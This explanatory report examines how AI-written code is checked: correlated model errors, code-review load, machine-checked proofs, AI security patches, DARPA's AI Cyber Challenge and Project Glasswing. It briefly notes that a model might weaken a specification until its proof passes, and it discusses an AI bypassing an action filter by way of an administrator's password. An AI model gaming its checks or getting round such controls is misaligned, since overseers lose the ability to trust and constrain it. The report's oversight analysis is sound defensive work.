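Most of the failures came from the same geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them is very large, so the program reports that they don't fit even when they do. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to compare angles.

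Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs vote, 17,296 groups in all. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program total, and the other 47 average about 173. The median is zero for both. The share with no failures and the worst group's result may be more informative. Of the single programs, 56 per cent had no failures, compared with 68 per cent of groups, and the worst group failed 419 times. Many of the programs are wrong on the same 419 inputs, so any two of them in a group outvote the third even when it is right.

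A single specification is limited evidence, particularly one that has been discussed in print for forty years. Nogueira and colleagues tested more widely, using 224 contest problems, twelve models and five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and took a vote among the outputs of the rest. Average reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. These gains were 43 and 44 per cent, respectively, of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figure was only 27 per cent for groups of three and 24 per cent for groups of five.

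Using different models therefore helped most. Using different programming languages helped a little, and varying the prompt hardly helped, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. The programs failed together more on inputs at the edge of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted number, than on ordinary inputs. The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs by hand. For one problem, most of the 34 programs that failed made the same mistaken assumption about the shape of the input, even though they failed in 16 different patterns.

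Grouping models also does not always help. The strongest pair reached 0.97, while one of its members, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 alone. A team with one clearly superior model would do better to use it alone than to let weaker models outvote it. These scores will not carry over to the best models of late 2026, because the study used small or older models and deliberately chose problems of moderate difficulty for them. Vague company tickets also leave more room for models to share a misunderstanding than contest problems, which have precise specifications and one right answer.

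### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

If models make more similar mistakes as they get stronger, adding a second one as a reviewer will help less and less. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found signs of this in 130 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured how much two models agreed beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, counting two wrong answers as agreement only if both models chose the same wrong option. When they compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, they found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

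Nine models also judged written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51 against 41 per cent). Earlier work had found that models favour their own answers. Using a judge from another company prevents that, but the judge may still favour models that resemble it.

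Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in code, where stronger models failed less like the others. The two findings may conflict less than they appear to. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar strength, whereas Nogueira and colleagues used a mixed pool of twelve models, in which a strong model is mostly compared with weaker ones. The measure for code also tends to be low for such unequal pairs. If one program fails one test out of ten and another fails five, their failures cannot overlap by much more than chance, even if the one failure is among the five. This could explain part of the difference, but the trend may also differ between multiple-choice questions and programs.

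Neither study used the current best models, and neither measured how often a model overlooks flaws that another model put into a program, which is the most important measure for code review. Measuring this with Ghanem's ratio would take fairly few resources. Until someone does, it seems sensible to choose a reviewing model from a different developer, but not to count it as a fully independent check.

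Ghanem argues that a human reviewer's blind spots probably overlap less with those of the model that wrote the code than a second model's would, because people and language models learned to program in such different ways. Knight and Leveson showed that people share errors with each other, but Ghanem replies that this doesn't matter when the code's author is a model. The argument is plausible but not established, and a team can easily lose the advantage. A reviewer who first reads the AI's summary of its change, with its assurance that all permissions are in place, will tend to interpret the code in light of that summary. Ghanem suggests that reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the AI's.

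### How much people can read

Code review used to keep up with code writing through what Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, calls a "happy accident". A senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, and the team learned how its system worked in the process. An agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a page.

Two large data sets show the effect on reviews. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers at companies that use Faros' software to measure engineering work. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The other data set comes from a working paper by two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, which Woodruff (2026) describes in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. It covers about 720,000 engineers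 at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. The paper uses differences in when firms adopted AI coding tools to compare them before and after adoption.

| Change with AI adoption | Faros | Chen and Stratton, according to Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | +16.2% (merged, per developer) | +35.7% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +156.6% (median) | +59.9% |
| Time in review | +441.5% (median), +199.6% (mean) | +58.5% |
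| Comments per pull request | +25% | +38.6% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% | No significant change |

Both find that reviews take longer and produce more comments, so there is little doubt about either effect. They differ on how much longer reviews take and whether more bugs get through.

The Harvard figures are probably closer to the truth. Most teams will have used AI least in the early quarters and most in the later ones, so Faros's comparison includes whatever else changed at these companies over two years. Its review times come from task-tracking systems, where a task can stay marked "in review" over a weekend when nobody is reading it. Faros also published only statistically significant changes, which leaves out measures that barely moved, and it sells a product to companies worried about these problems.

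The 242 per cent rise in incidents per pull request in the blog post about DORA's 2026 report also seems to come from Faros. It is hard to reconcile with the much smaller rise in monthly incidents. An average of percentage increases can be this large when a few teams start from almost no incidents, in which case the figure is misleading about the other teams.

Faros found that the average pull request grew by 51.3 per cent and touched 59.7 per cent more files. Reviewers therefore have more to read in each pull request, as well as more pull requests to review. AI agents reviewed 25 per cent of pull requests, up from none in the company's previous data.

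The number of pull requests merged without any review, by a person or an AI, rose by 31.3 per cent. This is a relative increase, so it doesn't mean that a third of all changes go in unread. Faros doesn't give the starting level. If 10 in every 100 pull requests had no review before, about 13 would have none now. If Faros counted pull requests rather than their share of the total, part of the rise reflects the larger number of merges. The figure also leaves out cursory reviews, such as approving a 900-line change after forty seconds, because they still count as reviews. Newman and colleagues' interviewees describe shallow and skipped reviews, and cite fatigue as a cause, but nobody can tell from interviews how common these are.

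In Chen and Stratton's data, by contrast, the typical firm responds to more code by putting more work into reviewing it. The firms moved people from writing to reviewing, spending an estimated 22.7 per cent less labour on coding and 43.4 per cent more on review. Woodruff had written earlier the same week that most teams end up approving changes with little scrutiny, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

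These results are only partly reassuring. The companies studied pay for detailed analytics of their engineering, so they are probably more disciplined than most. The paper counts bug reports in a tracking system and has no data on outages. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, also sells such analytics and promoted an early version of the study by saying that code quality did not seem to suffer. Woodruff reads the slower reviews as proof that reviewers are catching the extra mistakes, because pull requests rose by 35.7 per cent and completed tasks by only 13.7 per cent. That may be right, but it is also possible that each task now takes more pull requests, or that the extra ones were not worth much.

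Companies will want to remove the delay that human review adds. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, find that large gains in writing code shrink considerably before they reach released software, because of the human work later in the process. Chen and Stratton estimate that software output will be 57.8 per cent higher by 2031 if reviewing continues at its present pace, and 341.4 per cent higher if it speeds up as much as coding has. Smaller changes and better tests would shorten reviews, but so would approving code unread, and a chart of average approval times would not show the difference.

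Hiring more reviewers helps less than one might expect, because most reviews are done by people who already know the code. In Chen and Stratton's data, they did 82.8 per cent of the reviews. People used to gain that knowledge by writing code and reading each other's, but both may now teach them less. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 50 per cent said that code review had become less valuable for learning new approaches, and 28 per cent disagreed. In the LeadDev survey, only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

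In the Harvard study, 79.1 per cent of firms have AI tools for reviewing code, although people still do most of the reviews. These tools don't seem to have solved the problem so far. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for reviews did not report less difficulty in keeping up with the volume. The tools may still help, since developers with the longest queues may be the first to try them, and many respondents said that AI made their reviews better and faster. Developers found it more helpful when organisations gave people time for reviewing and made code authors clean up their changes first. The researchers therefore recommend that code authors use AI to review their changes before submitting them to a colleague.

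The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans", according to Newman and colleagues. The Debian project, which maintains a widely used operating system, requires a human review of every pull request. Without human review, the only checks are tests, analysers and models, which won't catch a wrong specification. If people have to review everything, they have less time for each change as the number of changes grows. Faros suggests dividing the code by risk, so that people read security-sensitive and customer-facing parts and agents may approve the rest. That seems reasonable if someone keeps the division up to date, though whoever sorts the tickets might misclassify the invoice page as low-risk.

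Experiments on how well people review AI-written code would help to settle these disputes, but there are very few. Ghanem describes a 2022 experiment by Perry and colleagues as the only direct measurement of people supervising an AI author. Its participants wrote less secure code with an assistant and trusted it more. But they were writing code with help, not reviewing finished pull requests with many more waiting. Teams can partly fill this gap by testing their own reviewers. Ghanem recommends adding known flaws to the changes reviewers receive, counting how many they catch, and checking whether that number falls as the queue grows. A reviewer who never rejects changes from a model known to make mistakes is not really checking them.

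## Machine-checked proofs and what they leave open

Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that code has a stated property. The proof can cover every possible input, including those no tester thought of. For decades this was too expensive for ordinary software. AI models can now write many of the proofs, so the hard part is increasingly deciding what to prove.

### How a proof works

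The benchmark *AlgoVeri* (2026) divides a verified program into a specification, an implementation (the code itself) and a proof. Suppose the online shop needs a function that sorts prices from lowest to highest. Someone first writes the specification in a formal language. It might require that, for any input list, no price in the sorted list is higher than the one after it.

The next step is the proof. Suppose the function starts with an empty list and inserts the prices one at a time, each just before the first higher price. An empty list is in order. If the list is in order before an insertion, it stays in order, because everything before the new price is no higher and everything after it is higher. The final list is therefore in order, however many prices there are. A formal proof breaks this argument into much smaller steps.

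Finally, a proof checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. In Lean, a widely used language for such proofs, a small program called the kernel does this. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says users need to trust only the kernel, not him or the software that helps to find proofs. Lean also has several independent kernels, so a sceptic can run the same proof through more than one.

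An AI model can therefore write a proof without anyone having to trust the model. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that if the model makes up a false step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. AI-written tests and reviews have no such safeguard. Dafny and Verus require more trust than Lean because they pass most of the logical work to an automatic solver, a large program in which a bug could let a false proof through.

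### Choosing the right property

The sorting property above is incomplete. A function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list also satisfies it, because an empty list contains no price higher than the next. The checker would correctly accept the proof, but the shop's customers would see no products.

The specification must also require the finished list to contain the same elements. Even that needs care. If three books cost 10 euros each, a function that returns every price once has kept all the prices but lost two books. The exact requirement is that every price occurs as often in the output as in the input. For an input list *a* and an output list *b* of length *n*, the full specification is

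*b*₁ ≤ *b*₂ ≤ … ≤ *b*ₙ, and count(*v*, *b*) = count(*v*, *a*) for every price *v*.

For a list of prices, only one output meets both conditions. But if the function sorts whole products, those with the same price could come out in any order. The specification also doesn't limit how long the sorting takes.

The checker only compares the code with the specification, so it cannot detect a condition that the shop wanted but the specification omits. Ghanem therefore leaves authority over the specification with people and recommends that whoever is responsible for the requirement review the specification, because no later check of the code will catch an error in it.

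Real proofs can have similar gaps. De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI model translated zlib, a compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original, for data up to about a gigabyte. The guarantee is useful, but a "compressor" that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. This gap is a good reason to keep running tests on verified code, and the AI's version did pass a test suite.

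A specification can also cover too few inputs. Many specifications include a precondition, which states the inputs the guarantee applies to. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark, gives an example in which a number *k* may be at most the number of distinct elements in a list. A model wrote a precondition requiring *k* to be smaller than that number. When the two are equal, which is a valid input, a verified program could return anything.

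### Proofs for 123 libraries

The usual example of how much work proofs used to take is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs on a computer can do, unrelated to Lean's kernel). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the start-up Theorem announced that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as evidence that verification no longer needs years of expert work.

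These libraries already had small test programs for fuzzers to run. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input could make the test program fail. This made the specifications much easier to write, because "does not crash" means the same thing for every library.

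The proofs rule out crashes and memory errors in 239 test programs for all inputs under 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Fuzzing could not do this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

Trying to prove that a program never crashes also exposes bugs, because no proof is possible if it sometimes does. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, and was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. Some of the proofs therefore apply only to a patched version, and anyone still running the old one has the bug.

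The guarantee is also limited to single-threaded test programs, which do one thing at a time, so it does not cover errors that arise when two parts of a program change the same data at once. Each library has only about two test programs, and the guarantee does not cover functions they never call. The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors, and compilers produce different machine code for the processors in most office computers and phones.

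The contrast is therefore a little unfair to seL4, because its proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much more than not crashing. Still, the saving in human work is surely very large. OpenNET reports that Claude's proofs total about 180 million lines, with 600,000 for a typical program. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions a billion lines, but 239 programs at 600,000 lines each would come to only about 143 million. Even that is too much for anyone to read, but the checker makes reading it unnecessary.

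A proof against crashes would not help with the shop's invoice page, which doesn't crash when its permission check is missing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work but rarely fails in a way that automated tools can detect. To rule them out, someone has to make the rule explicit. Public standards already do this for some software, though few online shops have one for who may read which invoice. In the October project, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for its format.

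Google DeepMind used a more ambitious specification for Signal, an encrypted messaging app. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote the specification under human guidance, and other agents then worked on the proofs without help. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. Otherwise, a model that could not prove a property might weaken the property until it could. The proofs show, among other things, that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.

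The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor works. People have to trust those 26,000 lines, which are three times as long as seL4's entire source code. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists what the work leaves out, including group chats, the phone apps and key generation. If an app generated predictable keys, an attacker could guess them and read the messages even though every proof was correct.

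### Does the specification match the request?

*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) explains that computers can score code and proofs automatically, but only if the specification captures what the user wanted. Many evaluations don't check whether it does, and report only how often the verifier accepts a model's programs.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a verifier's approval can be. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted 164 short programming tasks ten times each, writing its solutions in Dafny. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of those accepted had no postcondition, the part of a specification that states what the result must be. For these, the verifier had checked properties such as whether the program would finish, but not whether it would return the right answer. Only 1.9 per cent had a postcondition that referred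 to a separately written specification.

This does not mean Claude cannot write specifications, because the researchers copied their prompt from earlier work, and its example program had no postcondition either. The 1.9 per cent is also too strict a measure, since a postcondition can state the requirement without referring to another file. The 94.7 per cent is more informative, because a program without a postcondition has no proof that its result is correct.

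Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires the reference to a separate specification, but 11.5 per cent of its verified programs on one set of tasks and 14.8 per cent on another still failed tests that the system had not seen. In their example of a bad specification, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. Given 5, 3 and 7, the function can return 0 and still meet the specification. Wrong tests or faulty tools could explain some of the failures, so the share of bad specifications may be lower. On the second set, only 7.8 per cent of all attempts produced a verified program that also passed the tests.

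ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research, describes a more encouraging evaluation, in which Claude Code wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 per cent of problems. A stricter automatic comparison with a reference specification accepted 81.3 per cent. The true figure is probably in between, because a correct specification can differ from the reference, and some of those judged "arguably valid" may be wrong.

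One practical way to check a specification is to run it on examples. Formal specifications are normally logical statements that a computer can't execute, so *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) converts them into executable programs for its 581 tasks, which are based on contest problems. For the input list 3, 1, 2, a good specification of sorting should accept the output 1, 2, 3 and reject both 3, 1, 2 and an empty list. The first specification in the sorting example would accept the empty list, which would make the mistake obvious. As with ordinary tests, someone who knows the shop's policy can supply the examples, but any requirement the examples don't cover goes unchecked.

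Correcting the specification matters more than retrying the code. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) measured verifier acceptance and requirement coverage on 400 problems in four programming languages. It found that specification quality remained a bottleneck and that repairing the code helped little when the specification was inadequate.

People write faulty specifications too. People curated the specifications by hand for *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of larger programs with several modules. The researchers let AI agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong, and this exposed errors in both. An impossible specification is relatively harmless, because no program can pass it. A specification that is too weak is easier to overlook, because programs can still pass it.

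Company tickets are vaguer than these tasks, so specifications written from them will probably have more gaps.

### Outside the proof

A proof about source code holds for the running program only if the compiler correctly translates the source into machine instructions. The Claude and Signal projects avoided relying on the compiler by proving properties of the compiled program. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports the same approach for x86, the processor type in most servers and office computers. Such a proof depends on a formal description of the processor, and might not hold if that description is wrong or the chip is faulty.

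Other supporting software can also fail. The blog kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which Lean programs need in order to run. The bug does not contradict the proof, which was about the compression code, but someone who saw only the word "verified" might well have expected the whole program to be safe.

Some proofs are about a system's design rather than its code. TLA+, for example, is a language for describing designs, and Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, warns that a correct design doesn't automatically become correct code. The argument arose after Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had produced formal models of some code and 16 pull requests with fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept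 that the bugs were real but deny that such a run settles whether the code is correct. Their company sells formal verification, so it gains if customers think they need experts, but the objection is still sound.

In a proof, the behaviour of outside services is only an assumption. The checkout program that confused euros with cents could have a valid proof that it sends the right amount, based on the false assumption that the payment service counts in euros.

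### What a team can prove about an automated defence

A team can prove a good deal about the ordinary code around an AI model. Suppose a model proposes containment actions and a small conventional program passes on only those on a permitted list. The team can prove that this program never lets other actions through. The proof treats the model's output as an arbitrary input, so it holds even if the model is wrong or an attacker has manipulated it. The team could also prove that the program records every action before carrying it out.

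Such a proof still relies on facts about the network. If the model has another way to reach the computers, such as an administrator's password, it can bypass the program. The list may also be out of date. It may still allow the defence to isolate a laptop that used to be spare but that the accountant now uses. Isolating that laptop would do harm, even though the proof is still valid.

Proofs about the model itself are much harder. Its behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers set by training, and nobody has a formal specification of the right answer for every possible alert. Researchers can prove narrow properties of small neural networks, for example that a tiny change to an input leaves the answer the same, but such a proof does not show that the answer is correct.

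Logs alone cannot prove that an alert is a real attack. A thief with an accountant's password could leave exactly the same logs as the accountant working from abroad. A program that has only the logs must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Evidence from outside the program, such as a phone call to the accountant, could settle the matter. The team can prove that the defence never isolates a laptop unless the model's score is above 0.95. But to find out how often a score that high means a real attack, it has to investigate past alerts and count how many were real.

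## Reviewing security fixes written by AI

Reviewers of security patches are under more pressure to hurry than other code reviewers, because whoever reported the unpatched vulnerability may not be the only one who knows about it.

### From a report to an installed update

Suppose the online shop lets customers add photos to their product reviews and reads those photos with a free, open-source image library. An AI scanner reports that a damaged photo can make the library write past the end of its reserved memory. A good report includes a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that triggers the flaw, in this case the damaged photo. The library's maintainers, who look after its code and are often volunteers, open the photo and see whether the library crashes.

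An AI agent can then draft the patch. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared seven automated patching systems and found that they all work in much the same loop. The agent may first look for the cause of the crash. It then writes a change, tests it, and tries again if a test fails. The tests usually check that the program still builds, that the damaged photo no longer crashes it, and that it passes the project's own test suite.

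Next, a maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to merge it. The project then releases a new version, but the shop keeps running the old one until someone there installs the update. That person may first want to check that it works with the rest of the shop's software.

The steps that need people take the longest. In a 2025 competition, automated systems submitted patches after an average of 45 minutes, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a serious flaw found by the company's AI takes two weeks on average to patch. The two figures measure different things, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

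Installing patches adds a further delay. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes it 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner, so that users have time to update. Users also now have more patches to install. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual.

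### Patches that pass their tests and are still wrong

The image library's patch could pass all three tests and still be wrong. It might check the photo's size only at the line that crashed. If another function relies on the same false size, a slightly different photo would still get through. The patch might also reject every photo that contains location data, because the damaged one did, and the tests would miss this if the suite has no such photo. Or it might return colours in a different order, which would be harmless inside the library but would turn the shop's pictures blue.

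Researchers knew that a patch could pass every test and still be wrong before language models could write patches. Early systems for automated program repair, such as GenProg, tried many small changes to a faulty program until one passed all the tests. In 2015 Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems. The overwhelming majority were wrong, and most of those amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality. Qi's team then built Kali, a system that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the others. Researchers in this field therefore call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests and "correct" only if it fixes the fault.

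Zhang and colleagues measured how much the two still differ. They gave two AI agents 63 flaws that the organisers of the 2025 competition had planted in real open-source programs, along with an input that triggered each flaw. One agent was Claude Code, a general coding agent, and the other was MultiRetrieval, a simple agent specialised in security patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and tried to patch each flaw in three separate runs. Two reviewers then independently read the patches that passed the automatic checks.

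| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | 53 | 57 |
| Flaws with a patch that also passed expert review | 33 | 31 |
| Share lost in expert review | 38% | 46% |

Claude Code's fixes passed the automatic checks for 84 per cent of the flaws, and the other agent's for 90 per cent. After expert review, these figures fell to 52 and 49 per cent. The review also reversed the agents' ranking, but a difference of two flaws is too small to show that Claude Code is better.

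Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, and current models would surely get more of these patches right. But the share of plausible patches that are wrong may not have improved as much, because a better model also gets more patches past the tests. Finding out would require repeating the review, which took two person-weeks. The two agents' model use cost about $340 in total, so checking the patches almost certainly cost far more than writing them.

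The reviewers' examples show why the tests missed so much. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, agents often limited the number of rounds without fixing the cause. A patch to one image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures. A patch to a library that unpacks archives should only have checked whether links inside an archive pointed to a forbidden place, but it rewrote the links, which could break any software that relies on them. Another patch removed a line that freed memory, so the program's memory use slowly grew.

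Some errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge. In Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, agents confused the length stated in a data packet with the length the program has verified. A reviewer who doesn't know Wireshark could easily make the same mistake, so expert review helps only if the reviewer knows the program.

Better automatic checks can catch some of these errors. In the competition, the teams with more accurate patches tested them against several triggering inputs, ran a fuzzer on the patched program or asked a model to criticise the patch. A fuzzer may well find the slightly different photo that still crashes the library, but it won't detect blue pictures. A model might detect them, unless it misses the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the patch. A proof that the patched library never crashes would not rule out blue pictures.

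### The AI Cyber Challenge

The planted flaws came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Its predecessor, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, had machines find and patch flaws in specially written programs. In the new competition, systems used language models to do this in real open-source software. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours with no human help allowed. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

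The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, which is 68 per cent of all the planted flaws and 80 per cent of those the systems found. Many accounts confuse the two percentages. DARPA's own article says in one place that the systems patched 68 per cent of the flaws they found, and corrects this in a note at the end. Ghanem repeats the error.

To judge a patch, the organisers applied it, built the program and ran it against every relevant triggering input that they or any team had found. A patch for the image library would therefore have had to handle damaged photos from other teams as well as from the team that wrote it. Most projects could not manage such a strict test. The organisers also ran functional tests, but a patch that failed them earned no points and was not counted as an error. Zhang and colleagues note that the competition did not cover judging whether patches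 are semantically correct, meaning whether they preserve what the program is supposed to do. Some of the 43 may therefore be plausible patches that an expert would reject.

The scoring was also lenient towards mistakes. A team's score for each task was multiplied by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team that got half of them wrong had *r* = 0.5 and lost only about 6 per cent of its points. The organisers chose this formula to encourage experiments, while maintainers would soon stop reading reports from someone who was wrong half the time. Speed counted for more, since a patch submitted at the deadline earned half as much as one submitted at once.

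Patch accuracy ranged from 23.3 per cent for Fuzzing Brain and 31.7 per cent for Theori to 100 per cent for Shellphish, which filtered its patches strictly and fuzzed each one for five minutes. The winner, Team Atlanta, reached 83.8 per cent and the runner-up, Trail of Bits, 79.2 per cent. The rules also counted surplus patches for the same flaw as errors. Zhang and colleagues trace most of Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's errors to bursts of invalid submissions on one or two tasks, so most of the two teams' other patches may have been fine.

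Because the organisers know how many flaws they planted, they can work out what share a scanner missed, which nobody can do for ordinary software. But planted flaws may be easier than real ones. The organisers based most of them on past vulnerabilities, and a few were deliberate back doors, marked with the word "flag", that a patch only had to delete. About half could be found or patched with a single basic technique. All of them caused a crash or a similar alarm when a supplied test program ran. The missing permission check on the shop's invoice page raises no alarm, so success in this competition is weak evidence of success with flaws of that kind.

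In some respects, the results also understate what the systems could do. Two of the three top systems stopped working partway through, and a bug kept another team from submitting most of its patches. Claude Code or MultiRetrieval patched nine flaws in the laboratory that no team patched. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

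The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, of which the teams patched 11. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the competition's database, later counted 25 found and 12 patched. On either count, the teams patched a smaller share of the real flaws they found (61 or 48 per cent) than of the planted ones. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, all 11 patches were for Java programs, and the six real flaws in C programs went unpatched. Three of the 11 patches had no input that triggered the flaw, so nobody could run the simplest test, which is to check whether that input still causes a crash.

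DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is defined in its presentation as the cost of one success of any kind, including an input that triggers a flaw or a correct judgement on somebody else's report, as well as a fix. The seven teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 distinct planted and real flaws they patched. A single system would cost less than that per flaw, because all seven teams did the same work, but much more than $152.

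### CodeMender and Claude Security

Outside the competition, companies have kept a person reviewing AI-written fixes before release. Google DeepMind's CodeMender patches newly found flaws and rewrites existing code to prevent whole classes of them. The Hacker News (2025) quotes CodeMender's developers as saying that open-source projects accepted 72 of its fixes in the first six months, some of them in projects of up to 4.5 million lines. As one check, a language model compares the program before and after each patch and flags any change in function. Google DeepMind (2025) stated that its researchers also reviewed every patch before sending it to a project.

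Each of the 72 fixes therefore passed two human reviews, one at Google and one by the maintainers, which makes the number more convincing than a count of patches that passed tests. But calculating a success rate would also require the number of patches that Google or the maintainers rejected. The 72 fixes are also weak evidence of how CodeMender would perform without Google's reviewers.

Anthropic's *Claude Security* scans a customer's own code and proposes fixes, which people then apply. Anthropic reports that customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks after its 2026 launch. This count can't fairly be compared with CodeMender's 72 fixes in eight times as long, because a fix for an open-source project has to wait for a maintainer, while a company can patch its own code without anyone else's permission. No one outside Anthropic and its customers confirmed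 that the 2,100 flaws were real or that the patches were correct. Customers may have varied in how carefully they reviewed the patches, from reading each one closely to accepting any that passed their tests.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026. About 50 organisations used Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public, to search their own software for vulnerabilities. After a month they had found more than 10,000 that they or the model rated high or critical. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software itself, and publishes the results on a dashboard. The figures for 2 November 2026, from Anthropic (2026), are as follows:

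| Stage | Findings | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 | Claude models |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Outside security firms |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Outside security firms |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Security firms and Anthropic |
| Reported without review | 3,225 | Anthropic |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers |

Glasswing mainly tests how well AI finds flaws, because maintainers produce and release the patches. They may use AI to write them, but the dashboard does not record this. It does show where reports pile up. Five sixths of the possible flaws had no outside review. Of those that reviewers confirmed, more than 4,000 had not gone to maintainers as reviewed reports, which Anthropic attributes to limited capacity. Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. That share should rise, because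 many of the reports were only weeks old.

The queue of possible flaws awaiting human review is growing. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that in early October people had reviewed about 6,000 of just over 29,000 possible flaws. Less than four weeks later, there were almost 9,000 more possible flaws, and people had reviewed only a few hundred more.

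The dashboard tracks flaws only until a patch is released, and Anthropic warns that users may not have widely installed it. The number of computers still running the old version matters more to their owners than any figure in the table. The patch count can also slightly overstate the project's effect. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a flaw as patched if a patch landed after the report was sent, so the maintainers may have been responding to somebody else's report.

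Outsiders have found the numbers hard to check. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking readers to trust data it would not release in detail. Some of the secrecy is justified, since details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic's answer is a public ledger containing a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each finding's description. Once Anthropic publishes a description, anyone can check that it matches the hash, but until then nobody can tell from the ledger whether the finding is any good.

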